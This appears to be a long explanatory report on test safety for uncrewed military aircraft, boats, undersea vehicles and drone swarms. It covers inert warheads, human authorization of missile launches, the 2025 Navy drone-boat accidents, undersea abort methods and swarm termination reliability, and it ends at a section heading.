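Engineers can test the warhead separately by detonating it on a stand surrounded by panels, then calculate what it would have done at the position the telemetry recorded. This method works well if the parts behave the same way together as they do apart. The method would miss a fault such as a hard launch cracking the connection between the fuze and the main charge.

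### Why an inert weapon is still dangerous

An inert weapon still has mass, speed and fuel. An AIM-120, the air-to-air missile that the YFQ-42A fired, might still weigh 110 kilograms after its propellant has burned. Its energy at 1,000 meters per second would then be

½ × 110 × 1,000² = 55 million joules,

about as much as 13 kilograms of TNT releases. The missile slows down as it falls, and it delivers its energy to one spot instead of throwing fragments in every direction. It would still kill anyone it hit.

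Fuel adds a risk of fire. If the motor fails to light, the missile hits the ground with all its propellant on board, and the propellant can burn or explode. The batteries in small electric drones can also burn or explode, on a smaller scale.

An inert missile that misses its target has no warhead to break it up, so it may fly on in one piece. A flight termination system can fit in the space the warhead would have taken. Ending a flight early can also save the target. In January 2022, a crewed F-15EX fired an AIM-120D at a target drone over the Gulf of Mexico, and the Air Force ended the missile's flight early once it judged the test a success, according to Defense News' *Eagle II gets its claws* (2022).

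How much the hazard area shrinks without a warhead depends on how well the range can predict where the weapon will land. In the earlier example of a bomb dropped from a drone, fragments accounted for 200 of the 260 meters of buffer. Without them, 60 meters remain for navigation, targeting and aiming errors. Allowing another 40 meters for a bomb that bounces, the range has to clear a circle with a radius of 100 meters around a fixed target:

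- with the live warhead: π × 0.26² = 0.21 square kilometers
- with the inert one: π × 0.10² = 0.03 square kilometers

The inert bomb needs about a seventh of the area that the live one does. For a loitering munition that could come down anywhere within 50 kilometers, the warhead makes almost no difference, because adding 200 meters for fragments enlarges the circle by less than 1%, from about 7,850 to 7,920 square kilometers. The range needs a geofence or a termination system to shrink that circle.

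Removing the warhead makes a loitering munition much safer, because a crash would injure people over a much smaller area. This can tempt a team to clear less ground than the munition could reach. A live round could also be loaded by mistake, so somebody should check the round itself before each flight.

### Chalk in a Maryland cornfield

Auterion, the company behind the armed drone test at Camp Blanding, demonstrated its software with chalk on a farm in Maryland. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian translation of an August 2026 Bloomberg article, five small quadcopters took off and formed a V. Their target was a working British tank, built in 1984, at the other end of the field. On a handheld screen, the operator picked five patches of the tank in the lead drone's camera image, flipped up a red cover and pressed one button. The drones flew the last 200 meters by themselves,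 each following its own patch, and hit the side of the tank one after another. The tank survived, and one drone burst into flames.

The weapons were not live, and the same person chose the target and authorized the attack. The demonstration therefore tested guidance but not the software's ability to find or choose a target. RTVI reported that Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that the company's software can also propose targets, which a person currently has to confirm before a strike.

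Using chalk instead of a live warhead kept the tank usable, which mattered because Meier had paid just over $100,000 for it. It also allowed the demonstration to take place on a farm, since a live warhead would have needed a military range. The drones were still a hazard, because a 3-kilogram quadcopter flying at 20 meters per second hits as hard as the same weight dropped from 20 meters. At that speed, anyone who wanted to stop the attack would have had 10 seconds after the button press.

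The live-warhead test came first, at Camp Blanding in January. Auterion reported that the three drones carried explosively formed penetrators, warheads that turn a metal plate into a slug that can pierce armor. They hit targets that, according to RTVI, were inflatable tanks. The later test used a real tank, but the drones hit it with chalk, so neither test could show whether they would stop a tank.

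### Missiles and bombs from uncrewed jets

Three countries fired air-to-air missiles from uncrewed jets between November 2025 and November 2026. Turkey and Australia also launched weapons at surface targets from their uncrewed jets.

| Aircraft and date | Weapon and target | Warhead | Who authorized release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilelma (Turkey), November 2025 | Gökdoğan missile, jet target drone | Not specified | Not specified |
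| MQ-28 (Australia), December 2025 | AIM-120 missile, jet target drone | Not specified | Operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft |
| YFQ-44A (United States), July 2026 | AIM-120 missile, digital target | Inert | Human operator |
| Kizilelma, July 2026 | JET-230 missile, target at sea | Not specified | Not specified |
| YFQ-42A (United States), November 2026 | AIM-120 missile, digital target | Not specified | Human operator, under program policy |
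| MQ-28, announced in late 2026 | GBU-39/B glide bomb, ground target | Not specified | Operator at a ground station |

Officials were much more willing to identify who approved a shot than to describe the warhead. The term "live fire" doesn't establish that the warhead was live, and neither does a destroyed target, since a missile can wreck a small jet just by hitting it.

Anduril's YFQ-44A, the other aircraft in the Air Force program that produced the YFQ-42A, first carried inert weapons so that engineers could check its handling. After that, the team tested in simulation whether the aircraft carried out operators' weapon commands correctly, and only then released a missile over the Mojave Desert, according to DVIDS's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026).

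An Air Force spokesperson confirmed that the missile was inert, according to *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026). New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* called it "live". The spokesperson is the better source. The confusion is understandable, since the motor burned and the Air Force itself called the event a live-fire test.

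General Ken Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, told Breaking Defense (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target" but declined to give details for security reasons. A missile's radar cannot detect a target that exists only as data, so the missile presumably followed simulated target positions. If so, the test exercised release and steering but not the missile's ability to find a real aircraft with its own radar.

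A person on the ground gave the order to fire, and the aircraft's computer then carried out the release. The Air Force says the sequence runs "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". It has not published how long an authorization stays valid or whether the operator can cancel it. Both matter when an aircraft waits for a better firing position after receiving permission.

A digital target makes a test safer because the range needs no target drone, which could malfunction and hit something, as one hit the Chancellorsville. The team can also place the target so that the missile flies toward the emptiest part of the range.

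General Atomics' YFQ-42A went through similar inert captive-carry flights before its first missile launch, according to Rogoway (2026) in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*. Airforce Technology reported in *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* that the jet launched the missile from its internal weapons bay at the Navy's China Lake range in California. Captive carry cannot test whether a missile released from a bay will drop clear of the aircraft before its motor lights. An inert missile tests this as well as a live one, provided its weight and balance match.

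In the Australian test of the MQ-28 on December 8, 2025, a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked a Phoenix target drone over the Woomera range and shared the data with the MQ-28 and an E-7A. According to Boeing (2025), the MQ-28 moved into position and an operator on the E-7A authorized the shot. The MQ-28's missile destroyed the drone. Australia's Defence Department did not disclose the MQ-28's sensors or its distance from the target, according to FlightGlobal's *Boeing MQ-28A Ghost Bat destroys drone in air-to-air weapons test*. Because the crewed fighter had already identified the target, the test gives little information about whether the MQ-28 could have picked the right aircraft by itself.

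In the later bomb test at Point Mugu, the MQ-28 could not release its bomb until the operator approved, according to New Atlas' *Boeing's Ghost Bat drone drops first precision bomb over California*. Boeing did not disclose whether the bomb hit its target, according to UA.News' *Boeing Ghost Bat drone drops bomb in US for first time*. The GBU-39/B steers itself after release, so if the operator approved a release with the wrong coordinates, the bomb would go to the wrong place whether or not it carried explosive.

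Baykar, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kizilelma combat drone, moved quickly from simulated to real firing. On November 19, 2025, it announced that the Kizilelma had locked its radar onto a crewed F-16 and scored a hit in a simulated shot (Baykar, *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA*, 2025). On November 29, the Kizilelma fired a real missile over the Black Sea and hit a target drone. Five F-16s flew in formation with it, according to Yaylali (2025), in *Turkey’s Kızılelma combat drone hits test target in all-Turkish setup*.

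Baykar claimed that no other uncrewed aircraft had demonstrated air-to-air combat, but European Security & Defence (2025) pointed out that a US MQ-9 Reaper had shot down a target drone in November 2017. How much the crewed jets controlled the Kizilelma's engagement matters more for safety, and TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* considers that question unanswered. The same uncertainty applies to the July 11, 2026 test, in which the Kizilelma hit a target at sea from more than 120 kilometers away with a supersonic missile, according to Kabakcı's (2026) *Türkiye's Bayraktar KIZILELMA hits target in 1st live-fire test with JET-230 missile*.

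### Does an inert weapon change the result?

Critics of inert testing can object that the weapon may weigh a different amount than a live one, nothing explodes, and everyone knows the target is safe to hit. The usual reply is that the software can't detect these differences, because the camera images, positions and weapon status messages it receives can be identical whether the warhead contains explosive or chalk.

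Engineers can add ballast to an inert weapon until its weight and center of gravity match the real one's, but small errors matter. A 3-kilogram drone carrying half a kilogram of chalk weighs 12.5% less than the same drone with a one-kilogram warhead, so it can accelerate and turn faster than it would in use. The YFQ-42A crash in April showed how badly an autopilot can perform when its weight and balance figures are wrong.

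If an inert round identifies itself to the aircraft as a training round, the software receives a different input than it would from a live round, and a learned controller could respond to the difference. The team can avoid this by making the inert round send the same code as a live one, as long as the people loading it have another way to tell them apart.

The lack of an explosion is a bigger problem when testing what happens after the first hit. Real warheads would have filled the air around the Maryland tank with smoke and fragments as the later drones approached, whereas the chalk raised only dust. Software that checks whether a target is still working could also order a second attack on a chalk-covered tank because it still looks intact. The El Paso accident probably began after a successful hit, when the gun kept firing at a falling drone. A digital target does not break up and fall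 unless programmed to, so a test against one could easily miss this behavior.

Knowing that the target is safe mainly affects people. An operator who approves a shot at an empty tank has no reason to hesitate, so the test shows little about how carefully they would check a target in combat. The reply about software does not address this.

A safe target can also make the software's task too easy. If there is only one tank in a field, the drone has no other tank to choose, so a hit there is weak evidence of how the software would perform on a road full of similar trucks. Inert weapons can help because they let a range park several empty vehicles close together, including some the software should leave alone, and use chalk to record which one the drone hits. A wrong choice then dents a truck and reveals an error to fix, whereas a live warhead could destroy several of the vehicles at once. The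 vehicles still have to be empty, because even a drone carrying only chalk can kill a driver.

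## Uncrewed boats and undersea vehicles

The open sea is harder to close off than a range on land, where staff can clear a field and guard the roads into it. Many of the safeguards used for aircraft also work differently on the water or do not work at all under it.

Flight termination brings an aircraft down within a distance the range can calculate beforehand. If a boat's engine stops, the boat slows gradually, stays afloat and drifts toward whatever is downwind. It also shares the water with yachts, fishing boats and cargo ships.

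No test range is large enough to contain a large uncrewed vessel until its fuel runs out. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Military Times, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the US Navy asked companies for medium uncrewed vessels that can travel 2,500 nautical miles (4,630 kilometers) at 25 knots, which would take 100 hours.

### Exclusion zones and notices to mariners

An exclusion zone is an area of water closed to vessels that are not part of the test. Within 12 nautical miles of the US coast, the Coast Guard can close an area for a set time, and federal regulations mark permanent danger zones where the armed forces fire weapons. Patrol boats can turn people away. Farther out, ships of every country have the right to pass, so a range can only warn them, as it does aircraft in a warning area.

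Mariners are warned by a notice to mariners, an official message that gives the coordinates, times and type of hazard. Authorities publish these notices and broadcast them by radio. Some skippers will not have read or heard them, so the range searches the area by radar, aircraft or patrol boat before the test starts. Large ships transmit their identity and position automatically, but many small boats do not, so a display of these signals that shows no traffic is poor evidence that the water is empty.

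A general announcement helps boaters less than a notice with times and coordinates. In April 2025, Naval Base Ventura County in California told residents to expect small uncrewed boats in and around local harbors until August. According to *Increase in Small Boat Activity, around Naval Base Ventura County, Local Harbors* (Verbis, 2025), staff would steer the boats remotely as they left and returned, and the boats would use no ammunition. The announcement covered a whole season and gave no times or coordinates, so a yacht owner could not have used it to avoid a particular test.

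The safety zone has to allow for a vessel that stops responding to its operators' commands. At 25 knots (12.9 meters per second), an uncontrolled vessel would travel 7.7 kilometers in ten minutes. A range can clear that much extra water or use a reliable way to stop the vessel sooner.

### Escorts, crews and emergency stops

An escort boat follows the vessel under test, warns off traffic and can carry a transmitter that stops the vessel's engine. It also puts its crew closer to the vessel than anyone else on the range.

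A crew kept aboard has the same job as a safety pilot. In open water, the crew often has minutes to decide, and someone can walk to the engine room and shut off the fuel. The crew has less time in harbors and canals. In 2020, a converted supply ship from the Pentagon's Ghost Fleet Overlord program sailed more than 4,700 nautical miles, almost all autonomously, but went through the Panama Canal under manual control.

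Newer vessels, such as DARPA's USX-1 Defiant, have no place for a crew. The Defiant team has practiced harbor entries and refueling at sea with no one aboard. In the refueling demonstration, the team pumped water instead of fuel. Like an inert warhead, the water made the test safer, because a burst hose would have spilled nothing that could burn or pollute.

Some tests have also dropped the escort. In 2026 the Navy ran a T38 Devil Ray boat for 192 hours on the Point Mugu Sea Range with no crew, chase boats or escort, according to Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026). The boat went about 400 nautical miles into the Pacific, held its station there and came back. This avoided putting people in danger alongside the boat, but it also left no one nearby to spot a fishing boat if the sensors missed one. Remote staff can partly make up for this. Naval Information Warfare Center Atlantic monitored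 its small solar-powered Lightfish around the clock as it crossed the Atlantic in 2025.

Like a flight termination system, an emergency stop should have its own receiver and cut the fuel, ignition or motor current directly. It also needs a button within reach of the people in danger, who are often in the escort boat rather than at the control station.

### How long a boat takes to stop

This example assumes that a vessel is traveling at the 25 knots the Navy asked for, that its operators need 10 seconds to notice a problem and send the stop command, and that the engines then run in reverse and slow the vessel by 0.25 meters per second every second. The actual deceleration depends on the hull, the load and the sea.

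stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

= 12.9 × 10 + 12.9² ÷ (2 × 0.25) = 129 + 333 ≈ 460 m

The vessel needs about a minute to stop. A fishing boat approaching at 10 knots would cover another 320 meters in that minute, so the operators would have to act while the two were still 780 meters apart. For a vessel moving at close to 20 knots, the speed DARPA reported for the Defiant, the same assumptions give a stopping distance of 315 meters.

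A vessel takes much longer to stop if its engine is cut without being reversed. Water resistance is roughly proportional to the square of speed, so a coasting vessel covers about the same distance each time its speed halves. If that distance is 500 meters, a vessel that starts at 25 knots is still moving at 3 knots after 1.5 kilometers and more than six minutes. An emergency stop that only shuts off the fuel therefore protects distant traffic but does little for a boat 200 meters ahead. Turning is usually a better way to avoid that boat, provided the steering still has power.

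### Collision rules and lost link

Ships avoid each other by following the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea. When two powered vessels cross, the one that sees the other on its right (starboard) side gives way, and the other normally holds its course and speed. Both must act if a collision is otherwise unavoidable. Every vessel must keep a proper lookout and stay clear of a vessel that has broken down.

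These rules are hard to write into software because some depend on judgment, such as turning early enough and far enough for the other crew to notice. In 2026 the Navy tested whether medium vessels could perceive their surroundings and navigate by the rules, according to ExecutiveGov's *Navy Awards $1.2B in MUSV Production Agreements to 3 Firms*. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* reported that the vessels also had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on one input from a control station.

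That is an average of about 14 knots, at which the vessel in the example would stop in 170 meters instead of 460. The long run was therefore probably an easier test of collision avoidance than a run at the required top speed. Its value also depends on how many other ships each vessel met, since 26 hours on an empty sea would test almost none of the rules.

Lost link is harder to define for a vessel that runs for a day on a single input, because the plan includes periods without contact. The team can set a time by which the vessel must report and choose in advance what it will do if it can't.

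| Response to lost link | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the engine | Closed or sheltered water | The vessel drifts and becomes an obstacle |
| Hold position under power | Deep water with little traffic | It needs a working engine and navigation |
| Go to a waiting point | A route that the range has cleared | The stored route may cross new traffic |
| Continue the mission | Tests that plan for long silences | Nobody learns of a fault until the vessel is overdue |

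Stopping is usually the safest choice in a closed area, but a current of half a meter per second would carry a stopped vessel almost 11 kilometers in six hours, possibly into a shipping lane.

### The capsized towboat at Channel Islands Harbor

On June 23, 2025, support boats were towing uncrewed boats out of Channel Islands Harbor, a public marina a mile north of the naval base at Port Hueneme, for an exercise. The uncrewed boats were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot (4.9-meter) speedboats built by BlackSea Technologies. The exercise was part of Replicator, a Pentagon program to field thousands of drones by that August, and was mainly meant to test autonomy software from L3Harris and Anduril.

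Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* gives the fullest account, in a passage that Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces. The engines were in neutral, and the crews were not supposed to enable autonomy until the boats were well out to sea. One boat running L3Harris software lurched forward while still tied to its towboat. It sped up, slowed down and swung back and forth across the towboat's bow until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water.

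The drone then turned back and moved quickly toward him. The captain of a second towboat steered between them, and a third towboat pulled the man out. Manson writes that three minutes had passed since the drone first moved. The rescued captain declined medical attention, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

The Naval Information Warfare Systems Command blamed an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a fault had sent it. According to Manson, a safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had mistakenly sent a message that disabled the lock keeping the boat out of autonomy mode. Reuters, in a story Dawn published as *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), quoted a source who described both software failures and human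 error, including communication breakdowns between the boat's own systems and the added autonomy software.

These accounts are compatible. Disabling a lock should only make autonomy possible, so something else must have switched it on, and Manson does not explain what. If the source is right about the communication failures, they are a likely trigger, and an operator's mistake would be only part of the cause.

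Once autonomy was on, a safety rule probably made things worse. The software had to keep the drone boat 80 meters from all other objects, including the towboat. The rule is sensible in open water, but the towline was presumably shorter than 80 meters, so the drone could not obey it without dragging the towboat along. Why the drone later moved toward the captain remains unexplained.

The most important missing safeguard was a break in the propulsion circuit that no radio message could close, like the plug that disconnects a gun's firing power. The Navy had announced remote control as its precaution for harbors, but a remote message removed the lock. The towboat captain also could not stop the drone himself.

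Another hazard was girding, a familiar danger in ordinary towing, in which the towline pulls a tug sideways and rolls it over. Many tugs have a hook that releases the line instantly. None of the accounts mentions such a release on the towboat, and it would have helped only if the captain could reach it in the seconds before the boat rolled.

The towboat was there to keep the drone harmless until it reached open water, but its captain was the person most exposed to the failure. The other escorts rescued him, so the accident was not a reason to remove every escort.

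### The collision in July

A few weeks later, during another Navy test off California, one uncrewed boat stalled. While officials worked on what Reuters called a software glitch, a second uncrewed boat hit it on the starboard side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water.

Reuters obtained videos of the crash. They show the moving boat hitting a wave, rising out of the water and riding over the front deck of the stalled one, according to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025). The magazine said the stalled boat looked like a Corsair, built by Saronic, and the other like a GARC. This matches the Reuters report, which named the two manufacturers and verified the videos partly from the marking "GARC-096". Nobody was aboard either boat.

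Reuters' source attributed this accident, like the one in June, to a mixture of software failures and human error. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. The public therefore doesn't know whether the GARC was steering itself, whether it detected the stalled boat, or whether anybody tried to stop it.

Investigators could check whether the GARC's software applied only the collision rule for crossing vessels. The GARC came from the Corsair's starboard side, so if both boats had been working normally and crossing, the Corsair would have had to give way while the GARC held its course. Software that applied only this rule would have kept the GARC on course even though the Corsair could not move. A broken-down vessel should show special lights or shapes to warn others, but an uncrewed boat whose software has failed may be unable to display them.

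The most clearly missing safeguard was a rule that everything else nearby must stop when one vehicle stalls. At 25 knots a boat covers 100 meters in 8 seconds, so operators busy diagnosing one vehicle can't be expected to notice in time that another is heading toward it. The collision could easily have hurt someone if a technician had already gone out to repair the stalled boat.

### What changed by late 2026

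The Navy command held a safety stand-down right after the June accident, stopping work to review it, and said it was adding procedures. Manson reports that the boats got a physical button to block accidental commands and a prominent display of their current mode, and that rival companies were to begin sharing safety lessons. Both changes to the boats address the June failure directly, but neither would have prevented the July collision.

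After the July accident, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to Reuters' sources. L3Harris defended its software and told Manson that the operator who made the June mistake was not its employee. The Navy also put its office for buying uncrewed vessels under review. In May, before either accident, it had removed the office's head, Rear Admiral Kevin Smith, after its inspector general substantiated a complaint against him.

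In October 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Navy had stopped buying GARCs after an independent assessment found continuing performance problems linked to hardware limits. Officials also saw cheaper one-way attack drones as better suited to similar missions. BlackSea's new owner, Aevex, denied that the Navy had halted any orders and said it had simply completed its contract for 325 boats, according to Asianet Newsable's *AVEX Stock Crashes To Fresh 52-Week Lows*. Neither account links the end of the purchases to the accidents.

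Saronic and two other companies each won orders for ten medium vessels in September 2026. The Navy dropped the high-speed requirement for its next round of tests to attract more competitors. Slower vessels are also easier to stop, although the officer in charge of the program did not present the change as a safety measure.

Testing responses to failures would be more relevant to the 2025 accidents. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* describes a trial near Long Beach in which the two companies ran a 368-ton former Navy support vessel for about three and a half hours. The trial included emergency responses to system failures, and shore stations monitored it in real time. The companies reported the result themselves and did not list the failures. A useful list would include a stall in front of another moving vessel.

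### Stopping a vehicle that radio cannot reach

The Navy also plans to test extra-large undersea vehicles at Ventura County. It released the final environmental assessment for the facilities in April 2025. The US Navy's *Navy Announces Release of the Final Environmental Assessment/Overseas Environmental Assessment* (2025) covers both these vehicles and surface vessels. Once an undersea vehicle dives, the range loses most of its usual ways to watch and stop it. Seawater conducts electricity and absorbs radio waves, so a signal at 425 megahertz, a frequency used for flight termination, loses half its strength in about a centimeter of seawater. Satellite navigation fails for the same reason.

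Sound travels through water at about 1,500 meters per second. The crew of a support ship can send an **acoustic abort command** by lowering a transmitter over the side and playing a coded series of tones. A receiver on the vehicle recognizes the code, stops the propeller and starts the ascent. A transponder can reply to confirm that the command arrived.

An acoustic command takes 3.3 seconds to reach an undersea vehicle 5 kilometers away, and at 3 knots the vehicle moves only 5 meters in that time. Reliability is a bigger problem than delay, because echoes and engine noise can hide the command tones, and layers of warmer and colder water can bend them away from the vehicle.

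An undersea vehicle needs time and depth limits that work without any message. A timer ends the mission if the vehicle has not surfaced by a set time, and a pressure sensor ends it if the vehicle goes too deep. The vehicle can also abort if it detects a leak or a low battery. These checks serve as a run-time assurance monitor, with "stop and float up" as the backup maneuver.

An undersea vehicle can travel far even with a time limit. At 3 knots, a vehicle with a four-hour timer could surface anywhere within 22 kilometers of its starting point, an area of about 1,550 square kilometers.

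### Drop weights and two lost vehicles

A **drop weight** is a piece of metal that the vehicle releases to become buoyant. An electromagnet can hold the weight in place, so that it also falls if the battery dies. Few other safeguards are triggered by a complete loss of power. Large vehicles can instead use compressed air to blow water out of their ballast tanks, but at a depth of 300 meters this takes about 31 times as much air as at the surface.

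The ascent is slow. Suppose a torpedo-shaped vehicle 4 meters long and half a meter wide neither sinks nor floats, and drops 20 kilograms of lead. The lead weighs about 18 kilograms in water, so the upward force is about 178 newtons. If the vehicle rises on its side, with a drag coefficient of 1, its speed settles at

√(2 × 178 ÷ (1,025 × 2 × 1)) ≈ 0.42 m/s,

where 1,025 is the density of seawater in kilograms per cubic meter and 2 is the vehicle's side area in square meters. From 1,000 meters it would need 40 minutes to surface, and a current of half a meter per second would carry it 1.2 kilometers meanwhile. The range has to keep ships away from that whole area, because the vehicle can come up under one.

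Dropping a weight to float up is a bad response to a fault under ice. In February 2005, British researchers lost Autosub2, a research vehicle, beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. An inquiry could not establish the cause, but considered an unintended abort or a loss of power most likely. Any abort there would have left the vehicle where no ship could reach it. Under ice, the safer response to a minor fault is to turn around, and the drop weight is useful mainly in open-water trials.

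A drop weight also cannot save a vehicle whose hull fails. In May 2014, the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution lost Nereus about 9,900 meters down in the Kermadec Trench, northeast of New Zealand. The crew later found floating debris, which suggested that part of the vehicle had imploded. A depth limit protects against this only if engineers know the depth at which the parts will fail.

### Finding and recovering the vehicle

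**Locator beacons** have to work both at the surface, where a vehicle can transmit its satellite position and flash a light, and on the seabed, where it needs an acoustic pinger. Searchers might hear the pinger from 2 kilometers away, so a ship searching the circle of 22-kilometer radius would have to sail lanes 4 kilometers apart, almost 390 kilometers in all. At 3 knots that takes about 70 hours, so the pinger's battery has to last for days.

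People outside the test can also find a floating vehicle. On December 15, 2016, the crew of USNS Bowditch, a US survey ship, was recovering underwater gliders in the South China Sea when a Chinese navy ship sent a boat and took one about 500 yards from the Bowditch. China returned it five days later and said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object to protect passing ships. The United States called the seizure unlawful. A drifting vehicle can be a hazard to ships, so the support ship should be close when a test ends.

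A tether avoids the need to search for the vehicle. It can carry commands and power as well as pull the vehicle back, so it is useful for the first dives of an unfamiliar vehicle. But it shortens the route, adds drag and can catch on the propeller. As the June 2025 incident showed, it can also endanger the people holding it because it connects them to the vehicle's movements, so they need a quick way to let go.

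A recoverable exercise torpedo carries instruments and a pinger in place of a warhead. At the end of the run, a lightweight exercise torpedo typically drops its ballast and floats up, and a boat or helicopter collects it. The US Navy's REXTORP is a simpler version that does not run and is used to practice launches and recovery.

An exercise torpedo can still damage a ship by hitting it. The US Navy's heavyweight Mk 48 weighs about 1.7 tonnes and, according to the Navy, travels at more than 28 knots, so a hit would be like a car of that weight driving into the hull at over 50 kilometers per hour. Test teams can set a ceiling depth that keeps the torpedo below the target ship. If the ship extends 9 meters below the surface and the ceiling is 30 meters, the torpedo passes at least 21 meters under it.

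A torpedo must also be unable to turn back and hit the vessel that fired it. In October 1944, a torpedo fired by USS Tang circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of the 87 men aboard. Designers have since used devices that shut a torpedo down if it turns too far from its launch heading. Like the depth ceiling, this limit has to work separately from the homing software.

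## Drone swarms and multi-vehicle tests

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share data and coordinate with each other, so each one's movements depend on what the others do. Most range safeguards are designed for one vehicle and a few people with time to watch it. In the July 2025 collision off California, operators could not manage two boats because they were busy with the one that had stalled.

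### Pairs and attention

Any two drones in a group can collide, and a group of n drones contains n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 50 drones make 1,225 pairs. Breaking Defense's *Swarm Wars* reports that the Pentagon has already sent up to 50 drones at once, from different directions, against counter-drone weapons.

A range safety officer who spent 2 seconds on each of 50 drones would take 100 seconds to check them all. At 15 meters per second, a drone covers 1.5 kilometers in that time. Software therefore has to pick out the drones in trouble, but its errors also increase with the number of drones. If each drone's monitor gave one false alarm per 10 flight hours, the officer would get one every 12 minutes on average.

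Better displays help, but someone still has to notice when one vehicle is moving wrongly. At a Florida exercise in fall 2026, National Guard staff merged position reports and eight video feeds into one picture, according to ExecutiveGov's *Florida National Guard Tests UAS, C2 at Drone Crucible 26.3*.

### Will they all stop?

Standard 319 requires a flight termination system to work 99.9% of the time. Suppose an officer has to stop 100 drones, each with such a system, and that the systems fail independently of each other. The chance that at least one drone does not stop is

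1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

| Drones | Pairs that could collide | Chance that at least one does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0.4% |
| 20 | 190 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 63% |

For the chance of at least one failure among 100 drones to be 1 in 1,000, each drone's system could fail only once in 100,000 uses. Showing this reliability through trials alone would take about 300,000 successes in a row. A range can more easily limit how far a stray drone gets. A drone flying at 15 meters per second with five minutes of battery charge can travel at most 4.5 kilometers, and this limit applies even if the drone receives no command.

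Termination failures in a group of drones are probably not independent, because the drones often run the same software, load the same boundary file, use the same satellite signals and radio channel, and fly in the same weather. Suppose each of 100 drones has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to stop, and a tenth of these failures come from a cause that affects every drone at once. Compared with independent failures, the chance that at least one drone does not stop falls slightly, from 9.5% to 8.6%, but the chance that none of them stops rises from almost zero to 1 in 10,000. A team that looked only at the first figure would think the shared cause had made the test safer.

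### Keeping drones apart and inside

Altitude layers give each drone or small group its own height band. Fifty drones in separate 10-meter bands take up 500 meters. If every drone has the same wrong barometer setting, they all shift by the same amount and stay separated. The layers fail when a drone changes height unexpectedly, for example if its lost-link routine makes it climb, so the emergency heights have to differ too.

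**Minimum spacing** limits how many drones a test area can hold. Two drones meeting head-on at 15 meters per second need about 140 meters between them to turn away in time. In the 1-kilometer square used earlier to work out geofence buffers, drones at that speed have a free area 652 meters wide, which fits a grid of 25 at one height with about 20 meters more than the minimum between neighbors.

A drone that turns away from one neighbor may turn toward another. When two drones came too close in the Edwards test of the Watchdog monitor, each flew to its own waiting point. Fifty drones would need 50 waiting points and routes to them that keep the drones from colliding.

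A shared boundary is easier to check than 50 separate ones, but one wrong coordinate in it affects every drone. The team also has to decide what the other drones do when one crosses the warning line, because they may follow it toward the boundary if they keep formation.

### The Sydney drone show

A group stop command is a single message that makes every vehicle hold its position. Multi-rotor drones can hover, but fixed-wing drones have to circle. A civilian light show in May 2026 became a large, unplanned test of a group stop command.

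The Vivid Sydney festival hired the British company SkyMagic to fly 1,000 drones over Cockle Bay, part of Sydney's harbor, according to the NSW Government's *Vivid Sydney to light up Cockle Bay*. Tomlin's *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not* (2026) explains that show drones generally follow pre-programmed paths. The Vivid Sydney drones were choreographed and did not make decisions together, so the case is evidence about shared faults and group commands but not about swarm behavior.

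On May 25, SkyMagic's team ran into what the company called an unforeseen change in the radio environment after takeoff. Some drones lost accurate position data and began emergency landings, according to a company statement quoted in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*. The pilots used a stop command to hold the fleet in place, assessed the problem, and sent the unaffected drones home. DroneXL (2026) reported that 89 drones were lost, 83 in the water and six on the boardwalk. Nobody was hurt.

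DroneXL argued that the fail-safe worked as designed, but that the problem was how many drones triggered it within seconds. Landing straight down is sensible for one drone over open water. If each drone independently had a 1% chance of an emergency landing, a show would lose about ten, and a loss of 89 would essentially never happen. Weather can also bring down many drones at once. In Melbourne in July 2023, 427 of 500 show drones went into the water after the wind passed the fleet's limit of about 8 meters per second.

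The stop command probably saved many drones, but it has to reach them by radio, and a drone with bad position data may be unable to hold its position as ordered. Hovering also drains the battery. A witness quoted by Tomlin thought the drones hovered for about five minutes.

SkyMagic said that no drone left the show's safety boundary, but Tomlin cites reports of drones landing close to workers. Both can be true if the boundary enclosed places where people were working, which a weapons range would have cleared. About 100 of the drones reportedly carried pyrotechnics, which makes any landing near workers more serious. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB, 2026) classed the accident partly as a data-link occurrence and expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026. Until it reports, the explanation of the accident rests mainly on the company's account.

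Swarm Defense (2026), a spin-off from a drone light show company, claims that its software lets one operator control thousands of drones without collisions, and cites eight years of shows as proof. Shephard's *The new generation of defence companies emerging from the US UAV boom* reports that the Pentagon has ordered 4,000 attack drones from the company. The shows are good evidence that the software can keep drones apart on planned paths, but weak evidence that it can do so in an attack under jamming, when drones lose signals and change paths in flight.

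### Golden Horde and its fallback point

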